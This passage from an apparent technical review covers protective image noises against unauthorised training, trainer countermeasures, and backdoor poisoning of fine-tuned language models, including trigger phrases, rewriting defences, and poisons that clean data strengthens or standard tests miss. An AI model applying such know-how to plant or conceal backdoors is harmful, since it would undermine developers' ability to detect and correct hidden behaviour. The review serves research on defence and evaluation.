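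The paper tested neither greyscale nor ordinary JPEG. ARMOR's noise may partly withstand greyscale, because ARMOR's list of operations includes a colour adjustment whose lowest setting, in the usual software, removes about 90% of an image's colour. But the rule for choosing operations favours those that change the gradient least. An operation that wipes out the noise should change the gradient a lot, so ARMOR would tend to avoid the augmentations that threaten it most. A poisoner seeking protection against an unknown trainer might do better to choose the operation that raises the loss most.

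Against adversarial training with a radius of 2 on CIFAR-10, ARMOR held accuracy to 34.38%, close to the 31.47% for the noise from Fu and colleagues, even though ARMOR's search includes no adversarial step. The paper did not test adversarial training with a radius of 4 on CIFAR-10, which had done much better against that older noise, or augmentations that search for the worst case.

ARMOR takes relatively little computing time. Times in the next table are in hours on one graphics processor and include training the models that the poisoner needs.

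| Dataset | Error-minimising noise | ARMOR | Noise from Fu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 40.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 37.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 3.5 | 7.2 | 49.0 |
| VGG-Face | 5.6 | 11.6 | 52.8 |

ARMOR took an average of less than a second per photograph on the 53,811 training photographs in VGG-Face. But the poisoner in these experiments had the whole dataset and used it to train the auxiliary model. Someone with a few hundred photographs of themselves would have to train that model on other people's pictures. Huang, Ma and colleagues had shown that this can work when they used 100 people from a different face dataset to help make the noise for their 50 protected people. ARMOR was not tested this way.

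## Unlearnable images with simple patterns, and augmentations that adapt to them

ARMOR makes protective noise by simulating a list of augmentations that the trainer might use. A poisoner can also choose noise with a structure that survives most changes to the image, such as a very simple pattern or one spread across both coarse and fine detail. Several such noises from 2026 remain effective against mixup, CutMix and other fixed augmentations, but heavy JPEG compression still removes much of their protection. The main tests of these noises also mostly leave out a stronger defence, in which the trainer tries several random changes to each image and trains on the most disruptive one.

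### Noise made with a linear classifier

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, replaced the poisoner's deep surrogate network with a linear classifier, which scores each class by multiplying every pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. In their method, PIL, the poisoner first trains this classifier on the clean images. With $f$ for its scores, the poisoner then looks for the noise $\Delta$ that minimises

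$$0.9\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(\Delta),\,y\big)+0.1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x-\Delta),\,u\big),$$

and publishes $x-\Delta$. The first term is small when the classifier can read the correct label from the noise alone. The second measures how far the classifier's answer for the published image is from $u$, which gives every class the same probability. It is small when the classifier cannot tell what the published image shows.

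Suppose the classifier scores a photograph 3 for dog and 1 for cat, and scores the noise 2 for dog and 0 for cat. The scores are sums, so subtracting the noise from the photograph gives a published image that scores 3 − 2 = 1 for dog and 1 − 0 = 1 for cat, which is a tie. A new network can still get the training labels right by learning that an image with the dog pattern subtracted is a dog. That rule is much simpler than recognising a dog, but useless on clean photographs.

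Networks seem to learn the noise. When Liu and colleagues put noise from random training images on clean test images, a trained network predicted the noise's label 96% of the time. Making the noise for CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds, compared with about 27 minutes for error-minimising noise and 15 hours for the noise that Fu and colleagues designed to withstand adversarial training.

The next table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images. SEP is an older protective noise made with several saved versions of a deep network. Every row after the first also includes crops and flips.

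| Trainer's augmentation | No noise | Error-minimising noise | SEP | PIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.93% | 21.43% | 28.43% | 14.70% |
| Crops and flips | 91.45% | 24.82% | 8.94% | 12.87% |
| Rotation | 92.05% | 28.67% | 19.68% | 18.15% |
| Perspective change | 93.38% | 29.77% | 23.70% | 19.30% |
| Greyscale | 88.84% | 89.15% | 9.61% | 17.01% |
| Shuffled colour channels | 91.99% | 57.64% | 9.80% | 10.88% |
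| Cutout | 92.71% | 23.47% | 9.74% | 14.62% |
| CutMix | 93.49% | 29.39% | 12.02% | 10.79% |
| Mixup | 93.87% | 48.26% | 10.48% | 11.05% |

None of these augmentations raised accuracy on PIL's images above 20%. Mixup probably fails for the same reason it failed against a backdoor patch on every image of a class. It blends the noise and the label in the same proportion, so a linear rule that predicts the label from the noise still works.

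SEP did better than PIL in five of the nine rows, so PIL's clearest advantage is speed. SEP took more than seven hours to make.

Liu and colleagues argue that protective noise in general works by making networks behave more like linear models. They tested this indirectly, with a one-step attack on test images that works best against nearly linear models. For all eight noises they tried, networks trained with noise on half the images were more vulnerable to this attack than networks trained on the clean half alone. But a network can be easy to attack for other reasons, so this is weak evidence about why the noise works.

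They also explain why protected images do little harm to a model that has enough clean ones. In their measurements, the training gradients from protected and clean images were nearly at right angles. If the angle is exactly 90° and a share $\alpha$ of the data carries noise, a training step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on clean images by about

$$-\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}\rVert^2.$$

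The protected images only slow this learning down. With 40% of CIFAR-10 left clean, the network still reached about 89% accuracy.

### Spreading the noise across frequencies

JPEG compression is a harder test for PIL. JPEG rounds the strengths of the wave patterns in an image, and it rounds fine patterns more roughly than coarse ones because people notice errors in fine detail less. In the standard table for brightness at quality 50, the strength of the coarsest pattern rounds to a multiple of 16 and that of the finest to a multiple of 99. If noise raises a strength from 0 to 30, it rounds to 32 for the coarsest pattern and to 0 for the finest, so only the coarse noise survives. At quality 10, the strength of the coarsest pattern rounds to a multiple of 80, so the coarse noise disappears too.

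Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, therefore spread the noise over all frequencies, from broad changes in brightness to pixel-level detail. A small network generates the noise. At each step of its training, the poisoner converts the protected image into frequencies, deletes a random band of them and converts the result back. With $b$ for this deletion, the main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(b(x+\Delta),\theta),\,y\big)-H(\Delta),\qquad H(\Delta)=-\sum_{u,v}P(u,v)\log P(u,v),$$

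where $P(u,v)$ is the share of the noise's energy at frequency $(u,v)$. The entropy $H$ rewards an even spread. With four frequencies it is 1.39 if each has a quarter of the energy, but only 0.17 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. Another part of the loss encourages the coarse half of the image to produce the same prediction as the fine half.

FUSE still involves rehearsal, but the poisoner prepares for the loss of any frequency band rather than for particular augmentations. A model trained on FUSE's images after a filter had removed their fine detail reached 10% accuracy, compared with 57% when Cai and colleagues left the random deletion out of the rehearsal.

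Only some earlier noises depend mainly on fine detail, although Cai and colleagues say this of earlier noises in general. The same filter raised accuracy from 14% to 54% on images with LSP, a noise built directly from simple linear patterns, but only from 16% to 24% on images with error-minimising noise.

The next table compares PIL and FUSE under JPEG compression. The FUSE test also filtered out fine detail, and the two papers trained their networks differently, so only large differences between their results are meaningful.

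| JPEG quality | No noise (PIL test) | PIL | No noise (FUSE test) | FUSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 90.99% | 35.26% | 87.90% | 10.98% |
| 80 | 88.61% | 36.97% | 87.67% | 12.87% |
| 70 | 89.74% | 41.55% | 87.25% | 18.90% |
| 60 | 89.43% | 43.64% | 86.60% | 20.77% |
| 50 | 87.87% | 50.87% | 86.09% | 25.41% |
| 40 | 88.44% | 52.05% | 85.84% | 27.32% |
| 30 | 87.67% | 58.37% | 85.05% | 31.60% |
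| 20 | 87.06% | 67.89% | 84.40% | 35.16% |
| 10 | 83.90% | 76.71% | 82.24% | 54.56% |

Liu and colleagues describe PIL as strongly robust to JPEG, but the trainer chooses the quality, so the last row matters most. In that row, PIL lowered the trainer's accuracy by only about seven points. LSP took 2.5 seconds to make and protected better than PIL at every quality except 10, but greyscale conversion defeated it. FUSE protected much better than PIL, but the trainer still reached 55% accuracy, far above the "near random-guess accuracy" that Cai and colleagues report across a wide range of qualities.

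They also tested FUSE against adversarial training and three methods designed to remove protective noise. D-VAE rebuilds each image with a network meant to omit the noise. They describe AN-SDA as relying on detecting the noise. In orthogonal projection, the trainer fits a linear classifier to the protected images and removes the patterns the classifier relies on.

| Trainer's method | No noise | Error-minimising noise | LSP | FUSE |
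| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cutout | 95.10% | 20.63% | 19.87% | 10.13% |
| CutMix | 95.50% | 26.19% | 20.89% | 13.09% |
| Mixup | 95.01% | 32.83% | 26.99% | 14.35% |
| Adversarial training | 84.99% | 84.80% | 84.59% | 10.80% |
| D-VAE | 93.29% | 91.42% | 91.20% | 12.23% |
| AN-SDA | 92.76% | 88.01% | 64.34% | 25.07% |
| Orthogonal projection | 90.16% | 65.17% | 87.99% | 10.50% |

The result for adversarial training is surprising enough to need independent replication. FUSE protected far better than the noise from Fu and colleagues, even though only the latter includes an adversarial step. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reports that even noises built to withstand adversarial training fail once the trainer's radius exceeds half the poisoner's bound. PIL behaved more as expected, with adversarial training at a radius of 4 bringing accuracy to 83.36%, compared with 86.41% on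 clean images. Liu and colleagues call it a practical victory that the trainer has to use such computationally demanding training.

Orthogonal projection seems like a threat to PIL because it targets the kind of pattern that a linear classifier can find. It restored nearly all the accuracy on LSP, but PIL's main tests don't include it.

### Pretrained networks and colour shifts

Trainers often start from a pretrained network, which can weaken the protection as much as augmentation does. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet reached 62% accuracy after training on images with error-minimising noise, compared with 84% after training on clean ones. Their own noise, BAIT, works rather like a set of backdoor triggers. The poisoner makes one pattern per class. For example, they add the dog pattern to pictures of cats and other animals,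 and adjust it until a pretrained surrogate classifies the pictures as dogs.

BAIT held the pretrained network to 14% accuracy, and to 21% with mixup. JPEG compression at quality 20 raised accuracy to only 27%, but quality 10 raised it to 68%, close to the 74% for clean images. Li, Xu and colleagues play down the last result because such heavy compression visibly damages the images, but that damage matters little to a trainer who only wants an accurate classifier.

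FUSE was much less effective against a pretrained model. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP classified 79% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly before fine-tuning, 91% after fine-tuning on clean images and 86% after fine-tuning on images protected by FUSE. The protected images gave more than half the improvement that clean images did.

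Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, combined ordinary noise with a colour shift. For each class, the poisoner adds one fixed amount to every red value, another to every green and a third to every blue. JPEG mostly preserves such shifts because they change the average colour of each block. In a simplified version of the method, accuracy after JPEG was 81% on images with only the ordinary noise and 47% on images with only the colour shift. With the full method, it was 29%.

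The perturbation bound of 8 applies only to the ordinary noise. Image-similarity scores limit the colour shift instead, so comparisons with noises that stay entirely within the bound are not quite fair. A trainer can also remove a uniform shift by subtracting each image's average red, green and blue. Normalising each image's colour channels in a similar way, then applying JPEG, raised accuracy on these images to 68%. Wang and colleagues present this as further evidence of robustness because the other noises did even worse.

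### Training on the worst augmented copy

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Unlearnable*, applied MaxUp's rule to protected images. In their method, UEraser, the trainer makes five randomly transformed copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Each transformation combines uneven brightness changes, shuffled colour channels and an operation from TrivialAugment, a standard collection that includes rotations and colour changes.

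Once a network has begun to rely on the noise, a copy with the noise intact has a loss close to zero. A copy that disrupts the noise has a high loss, so the rule tends to select it. If each copy has a 30% chance of disrupting the noise, the chance that at least one of five does is $1-0.7^5$, or 83%. The trainer doesn't need to know how the poisoner made the noise.

On CIFAR-10, UEraser raised accuracy on images with error-minimising noise from 21% to 93%, and reached 85% to 93% on four other types of noise. Most of the gain came from the variety of the augmentations. Training on a single random copy gave 85% to 92%, and choosing the worst of five copies added 0.2 to 5.5 percentage points. In these tests, the trainer made five copies only for the first 50 of 200 passes. Making five copies for all 200 passes raised accuracy on LSP from 85% to 92%, but slightly lowered it on error-minimising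 noise.

UEraser takes longer than ordinary training, mainly because it needs more passes. Qin and colleagues say that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 usually converges in 60 passes. If computing a gradient takes twice as long as computing an output, making five copies makes a step take about 2.3 times as long. The standard 200-pass schedule would then take a little over four times as long as ordinary training. That weakens the argument that protective noise succeeds by forcing the trainer into computationally intensive adversarial training.

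Qin and colleagues also included UEraser's augmentations in the search for error-minimising noise, but UEraser still reached at least 89% accuracy. This is weaker evidence for UEraser than it seems, because the search produced poor noise. An ordinary model reached 44% on the noise prepared for all three kinds of augmentation, compared with 21% on the original noise. ARMOR later showed that changing only the step sizes can make such noise much stronger.

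### Searching for the worst augmentation with gradients

UEraser relies on a short list of augmentations that its designers picked by hand. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, let the trainer search a list of up to 18 operations. The trainer first fits a surrogate to the protected images until it relies on the noise, then keeps it fixed and looks for the augmentation $T$ that minimises

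$$-\mathcal{L}\big(F(T(x),\theta),\,y\big)+0.1\,\lVert\phi(T(x))-\phi(x)\rVert_2^2+0.1\,\lVert T(x)-x\rVert_2^2.$$

The first term rewards augmentations that make the surrogate fail. The other two penalise large changes to the image, measured in the features $\phi$ of a pretrained network and in the pixels. During the search, $T$ is a weighted mixture of all the operations at each of two or three stages, so the trainer can improve the weights with gradients. The trainer then uses the resulting augmentations in place of UEraser's.

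The next table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with this method (GAA), with random sampling from the same operations, and with UEraser as tested in three papers. AR, TAP and DC are older protective noises, and a dash means the paper's main results don't include that test.

| Noise | GAA | Random sampling | UEraser, Dang and colleagues | UEraser, Qin and colleagues | UEraser, Wang and colleagues |
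| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error-minimising | 80.00% | 77.29% | 83.88% | 93.38% | 82.08% |
| AR | 22.10% | 48.01% | 89.36% | 93.16% | 45.83% |
| NTGA | 54.95% | 80.28% | 90.21% | – | – |
| SEP | 78.06% | 70.76% | 89.74% | – | 22.79% |
| TAP | 80.00% | 77.29% | 88.39% | – | 66.46% |
| DC | 70.34% | 90.44% | 89.66% | – | – |
| Fu and colleagues | – | – | – | 91.02% | 43.34% |
| Colour shift and noise | – | – | – | – | 19.55% |

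UEraser's short list beat GAA on all six noises. GAA did only slightly better than random sampling on error-minimising noise, which was used for the search, and the two were practically equal on two other networks. (The GAA and random-sampling figures for TAP exactly match those for error-minimising noise, so one pair may be a copying error.) On three of the other noises, GAA did much worse than random sampling. When Dang and colleagues repeated the search on NTGA images, accuracy on them rose from 55% to 86%. A trainer can always repeat the search, because they have the protected images, but they would need to do so for each kind of noise.

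GAA doesn't seem to need less computation either. Dang and colleagues criticise UEraser for needing 200 passes, but train for just as long. They also ran 32 trial searches to choose the settings for each of two noises, and report no running times. But GAA did better on clean images, reaching 95.57% compared with 91.93% for UEraser.

This test included none of the 2026 noises. Dang and colleagues argue that a poisoner who prepared for some operations would only push the search towards others, but they leave the experiment to future work. Their argument holds only if at least one operation on the list still disrupts the noise, and a poisoner using something like FUSE would try to prevent that.

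The strongest evidence that a new noise can withstand UEraser is therefore the 19.55% that Wang and colleagues report for their own noise, but this result is doubtful. In their tests, UEraser reached only 23% on SEP, whereas Dang and colleagues got 90%. Wang and colleagues say they generally train for 80 passes, while Qin and colleagues say that even the single-copy version of UEraser needs more than 150 to converge. If the shorter schedule applied here, UEraser had too little time to work. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, UEraser reached 49% on the colour-shifted images and 50% to 53% on four older noises, so the new noise had almost no advantage.

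### Who moves last

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that lasting protection is impossible because the poisoner cannot change a photograph after publishing it. Once the trainer finds a method that defeats the noises used up to some date, they can train on photographs from before that date and ignore later ones. People's faces change slowly, so the old photographs remain useful for years. To give lasting protection, the noise would have to withstand every method invented in that time.

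Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this on Fawkes and LowKey, two public tools that alter photographs to prevent face recognition. One recognition model failed to identify protected people 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. The trainer then ran the same tools on other people's photographs and trained the model on both the original and the altered versions. The retrained model recognised protected people as well as anyone else. This augmentation also adapts to the poison, because it uses the poisoner's own tool as the transformation.

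Waiting for newer models also defeated these tools. LowKey and CLIP both came out in January 2021, and LowKey failed against a version of CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had fine-tuned on faces. Updating a tool did not protect people who had used the earlier version. A new version of Fawkes fooled one model every time, but the model's error rate was only 6% when half of a person's photographs carried the old version's noise.

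A poisoner could make adaptation harder by giving each user a secret, random variant of the noise, so that training on one person's altered photos would not help with another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest this but note that the trainer could still wait for better models. They conclude that people need legal protection from face recognition instead.

Their argument is strongest for faces, which stay valuable to a trainer for a long time. For images that soon lose their value, a year's delay might be enough protection. The trainer may also never look for a countermeasure if only a few people protect their photographs, because the model's overall accuracy would hardly change.

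## Rewriting text before fine-tuning a language model

The nearest equivalent of image augmentation for text is to have a second language model rewrite every training sample, since a trainer can't crop or mirror a sentence, and blending two sentences word by word would produce nonsense. If the rewrite keeps the meaning but changes the wording, it may remove a trigger phrase.

Unlike image augmentation, rewriting usually changes each sample only once, so the model trains on the same new text in every pass. This saves computation but makes the result easier to predict.

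### Several paraphrases of each sample

An earlier defence was closer to image augmentation. In *NCL*, Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2023) kept each original sample and added three paraphrases of it to the training set. They trained BERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their method also corrects labels that look wrong and uses a loss that makes the model represent a review and its paraphrases similarly.

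| Trigger | No defence | With the defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted word | 100% | 48.3% |
| Inserted sentence | 99.7% | 20.7% |
| Biblical style | 90.1% | 70.5% |
| Sentence structure | 97.0% | 83.8% |

Paraphrases did almost nothing without the label correction and the special loss. The inserted-word attack still worked every time, and the biblical-style attack worked 89% of the time. This is probably because the original poisoned reviews were still in the training set. Replacing them with the paraphrases would avoid that problem.

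The defence did much worse when the trigger was a style or a sentence structure. Label correction works only if the paraphrase removes the trigger. It found 83% of the poisoned labels when the trigger was an inserted word and 77% when it was an inserted sentence, but only 40% for a style and 33% for a sentence structure. A poisoner who expects paraphrasing therefore has a reason to avoid triggers that depend on exact words.

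### Rewriting with harmless examples in view

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) replaces each sample completely. In its method, open-book benign rewriting, the trainer searches a public collection of harmless samples for the three closest in meaning to the training sample. The rewriter then receives these three examples, the training sample and an instruction to remove any harmful content. Closed-book rewriting uses a similar instruction without the examples.

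They tested five backdoor attacks from *BackdoorLLM*, a public benchmark by Li, Huang and colleagues (2024). In each attack, the poisoner wants the model to answer harmful requests that contain a trigger, which is a fixed phrase such as "Current year: 2024". Some attacks use one trigger and others combine several. Half of the 800 samples in each training set were poisoned and the rest were harmless, whereas the image experiments commonly poisoned 1%.

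The table below shows the attack success rate, averaged over the five attacks, for four models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters. CleanGen is an older defence that filters out suspicious words while the trained model generates its answers.

| Model | No defence | Plain paraphrasing | Closed-book | Open-book | CleanGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.5% | 50.3% | 45.9% | 31.2% | 59.6% |
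| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.1% | 37.7% | 35.6% | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.7% | 29.1% | 28.5% | 16.5% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2% | 47.0% | 50.8% | 44.6% | 65.5% |
| Average | 74.6% | 41.0% | 40.2% | 30.7% | 49.0% |

Rewriting the text in any way provided most of the protection. Adding an instruction to remove harmful content made almost no difference on average, but adding retrieved examples lowered the attack's success rate by about another ten percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the open-book method was only 2.4 points better than plain paraphrasing.

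The percentages in the abstract are relative reductions, which look larger than the same differences in percentage points. Halloran and Bhatt report a 25.7% improvement over other rewriting methods, which is about 11 percentage points. Their 51% improvement over earlier defences is an average over four methods, three of which left the attack success rate above 67%. Compared with CleanGen, the best of the four, the relative reduction is 37%, or 18 points.

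It is also unclear how much of the remaining 30.7% is due to the backdoor. An attack counts as successful whenever the model doesn't refuse, and some models answer harmful requests without any poisoning. In *BackdoorLLM*, the original Llama-3-8B failed to refuse about 32% of triggered requests. If Llama-3.1-8B is similar, much of its 44.6% may not be caused by the trigger. Results for the same requests without the trigger would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give them for the backdoor tests.

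The retrieved examples mattered more when the poison had no trigger. In another test, 2% of 5,000 training samples taught the models to comply with harmful requests. On average, the four models complied with 69% of such requests without rewriting, 62% after plain paraphrasing, 60% after closed-book rewriting and 31% after open-book rewriting. Plain paraphrasing probably helped little because a faithful paraphrase of a harmful sample is still harmful.

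### Running time and ordinary tasks

Fine-tuning and testing Llama-3.1-8B took 4.68 minutes without a defence and 6.48 minutes with open-book rewriting, on one graphics processor. CleanGen took 33.67 minutes because it slows down every answer. Rewriting 800 samples took about a minute, so 52,000 samples would take a little over an hour at that rate.

Rewriting did not seem to harm performance on ordinary tasks. Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned the four models on LIMA, a dataset of instructions and answers, with and without rewriting, and compared them on seven standard benchmarks. With open-book rewriting, the average score stayed the same for one model and rose by 0.3 to 1.5 points for the others. Closed-book rewriting raised it by 4.9 points for Qwen-2.5-7B. (The paper gives this average gain as 8.1 points, but that figure matches the average relative change in its scores.)

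These benchmarks are a weak test of what rewriting removes. Six of the seven are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning that a model mostly has before fine-tuning. A rewriter could delete much of what LIMA was meant to teach without lowering those scores. A better test would be to fine-tune a model on rewritten samples that teach a skill it lacks, and check whether it still learns the skill.

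### What the theorem assumes

Halloran and Bhatt also prove that open-book rewriting is more likely than closed-book rewriting to produce harmless text. They suppose that the rewriter is in one of two hidden states, benign ($B$) or malicious ($M$), and that the context affects the output only by changing the probability of each state. Write $c^-$ for the context without the retrieved examples $b_1,\dots,b_k$ and $c^+$ for the context with them. Bayes' rule then gives

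$$\frac{p(B\mid c^+)}{p(M\mid c^+)}=\frac{p(b_1,\dots,b_k\mid B)}{p(b_1,\dots,b_k\mid M)}\cdot\frac{p(B\mid c^-)}{p(M\mid c^-)}.$$

The proof assumes that the first factor on the right is greater than 1, because the examples come from a harmless collection. Adding them therefore makes the benign state more likely. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption, and it does not show how large the effect is. If the two states are equally likely at first, a factor of 3 raises the probability of the benign state to 75%, but a factor of 1.01 raises it only to 50.2%.

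The last step of the proof also assumes that the benign state is at least as likely as the malicious one to produce harmless text. With this assumption, the proof shows only that open-book rewriting is no worse. The strict improvement in the theorem requires the benign state to be strictly more likely to do so.

Harmless text can still contain a trigger. For example, a rewriter could keep the innocent phrase "Current year: 2024" and still meet the theorem's definition of success. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee against a poisoner whose samples look harmless from the start.

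### A poisoner who expects the rewriting

Halloran and Bhatt did not test a poisoner who knew about the rewriting. All five attacks came from an existing benchmark and used fixed phrases, the kind of trigger that rewording should remove most easily. Their results are comparable to those for four-way mixup against an unprepared poisoner, and mixup looked much worse once the poisoner adapted.

The rewriter also chose the most probable next word every time, so the same input always produced the same output. A poisoner with the same rewriter and the same harmless collection could see exactly what the trainer would use, which isn't possible with random crops. The trainer could keep the rewriter secret or have it write a new random version for every pass. With the five passes used here, new versions would increase the total time from about 6.5 minutes to about 11, still a third of CleanGen's.

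*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that some poisons remain effective even after another model paraphrases every sample.

The trainer must also be able to trust the rewriter. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) showed in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that a rewriter's preferences can pass to the trained model through faithful paraphrases of unrelated sentences. When they instructed the rewriter to love dolphins, the trained model's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points. The effect was much weaker for three of the five animals they tried. The rewriter and the trained model were copies of the same model, and a rewriter from a different family might reduce the risk, but they did not test this.

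### When clean data strengthens a poison

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that mixing in clean data, a seemingly simpler defence, hardly helps. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect. Dilution may be one reason why mixup weakens image poisons, but mixup makes each poison fainter, whereas adding clean samples leaves every poison at full strength.

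Diluting harmful training data with ordinary data can also hide its effects from standard tests. Training only on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, the model almost never gave harmful answers in standard tests, but 22% of its answers were harmful when the prompt asked it to format them as Python code.

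*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes poisons that barely work until the trainer adds clean data. In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps had no effect, so the longer training doesn't explain the result.

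They found the same pattern in three other settings:

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poison alone | With clean data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving harmful answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading a handwritten digit as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B and the last is for a small image classifier. The increase in harmful answers is the most worrying but also the smallest, and it is calculated from the highest rate each model reached during training. In the digit experiment, the trigger already worked on the digits the poisoner had altered (0 to 4) when the model was trained on the poison alone, and clean data spread this existing backdoor to other digits.

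Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so training cannot separate their effects. It mostly links German to the task, which makes up most of the text, and the link has no effect in an ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean samples, the expected strength of the behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

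$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $q$ is 1 if the clean samples have the same task as the poisons and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, $L$ is 0.03 for 5,000 poisons alone, 0.63 with 5,000 matching clean samples added, and 0.76 with 100,000 added. Adding unrelated clean samples leaves $L$ at 0.03.

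The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions brought the rate of German answers back to 0%. General instructions did, however, raise the rate of harmful answers in the test for those, from 6.7% to 9.7%. The formula also doesn't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones.

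The result means that a trainer can't judge a suspicious batch by training on it alone, because the batch may become harmful only when combined with similar clean samples, which are the samples a trainer is most likely to have. It doesn't mean that clean data usually helps a poisoner, since Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only two small language models and many poisons work without clean data.

When Clarke and colleagues removed the trigger names from every sample, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings, which suggests that a rewriter that reliably removes the trigger would work well. A less reliable rewriter might strengthen the poisons it misses, because each poison it cleans could become a matching clean sample that reinforces them. Halloran and Bhatt did not report how many triggers survived their rewriting, so it is unclear whether this happened in their tests.
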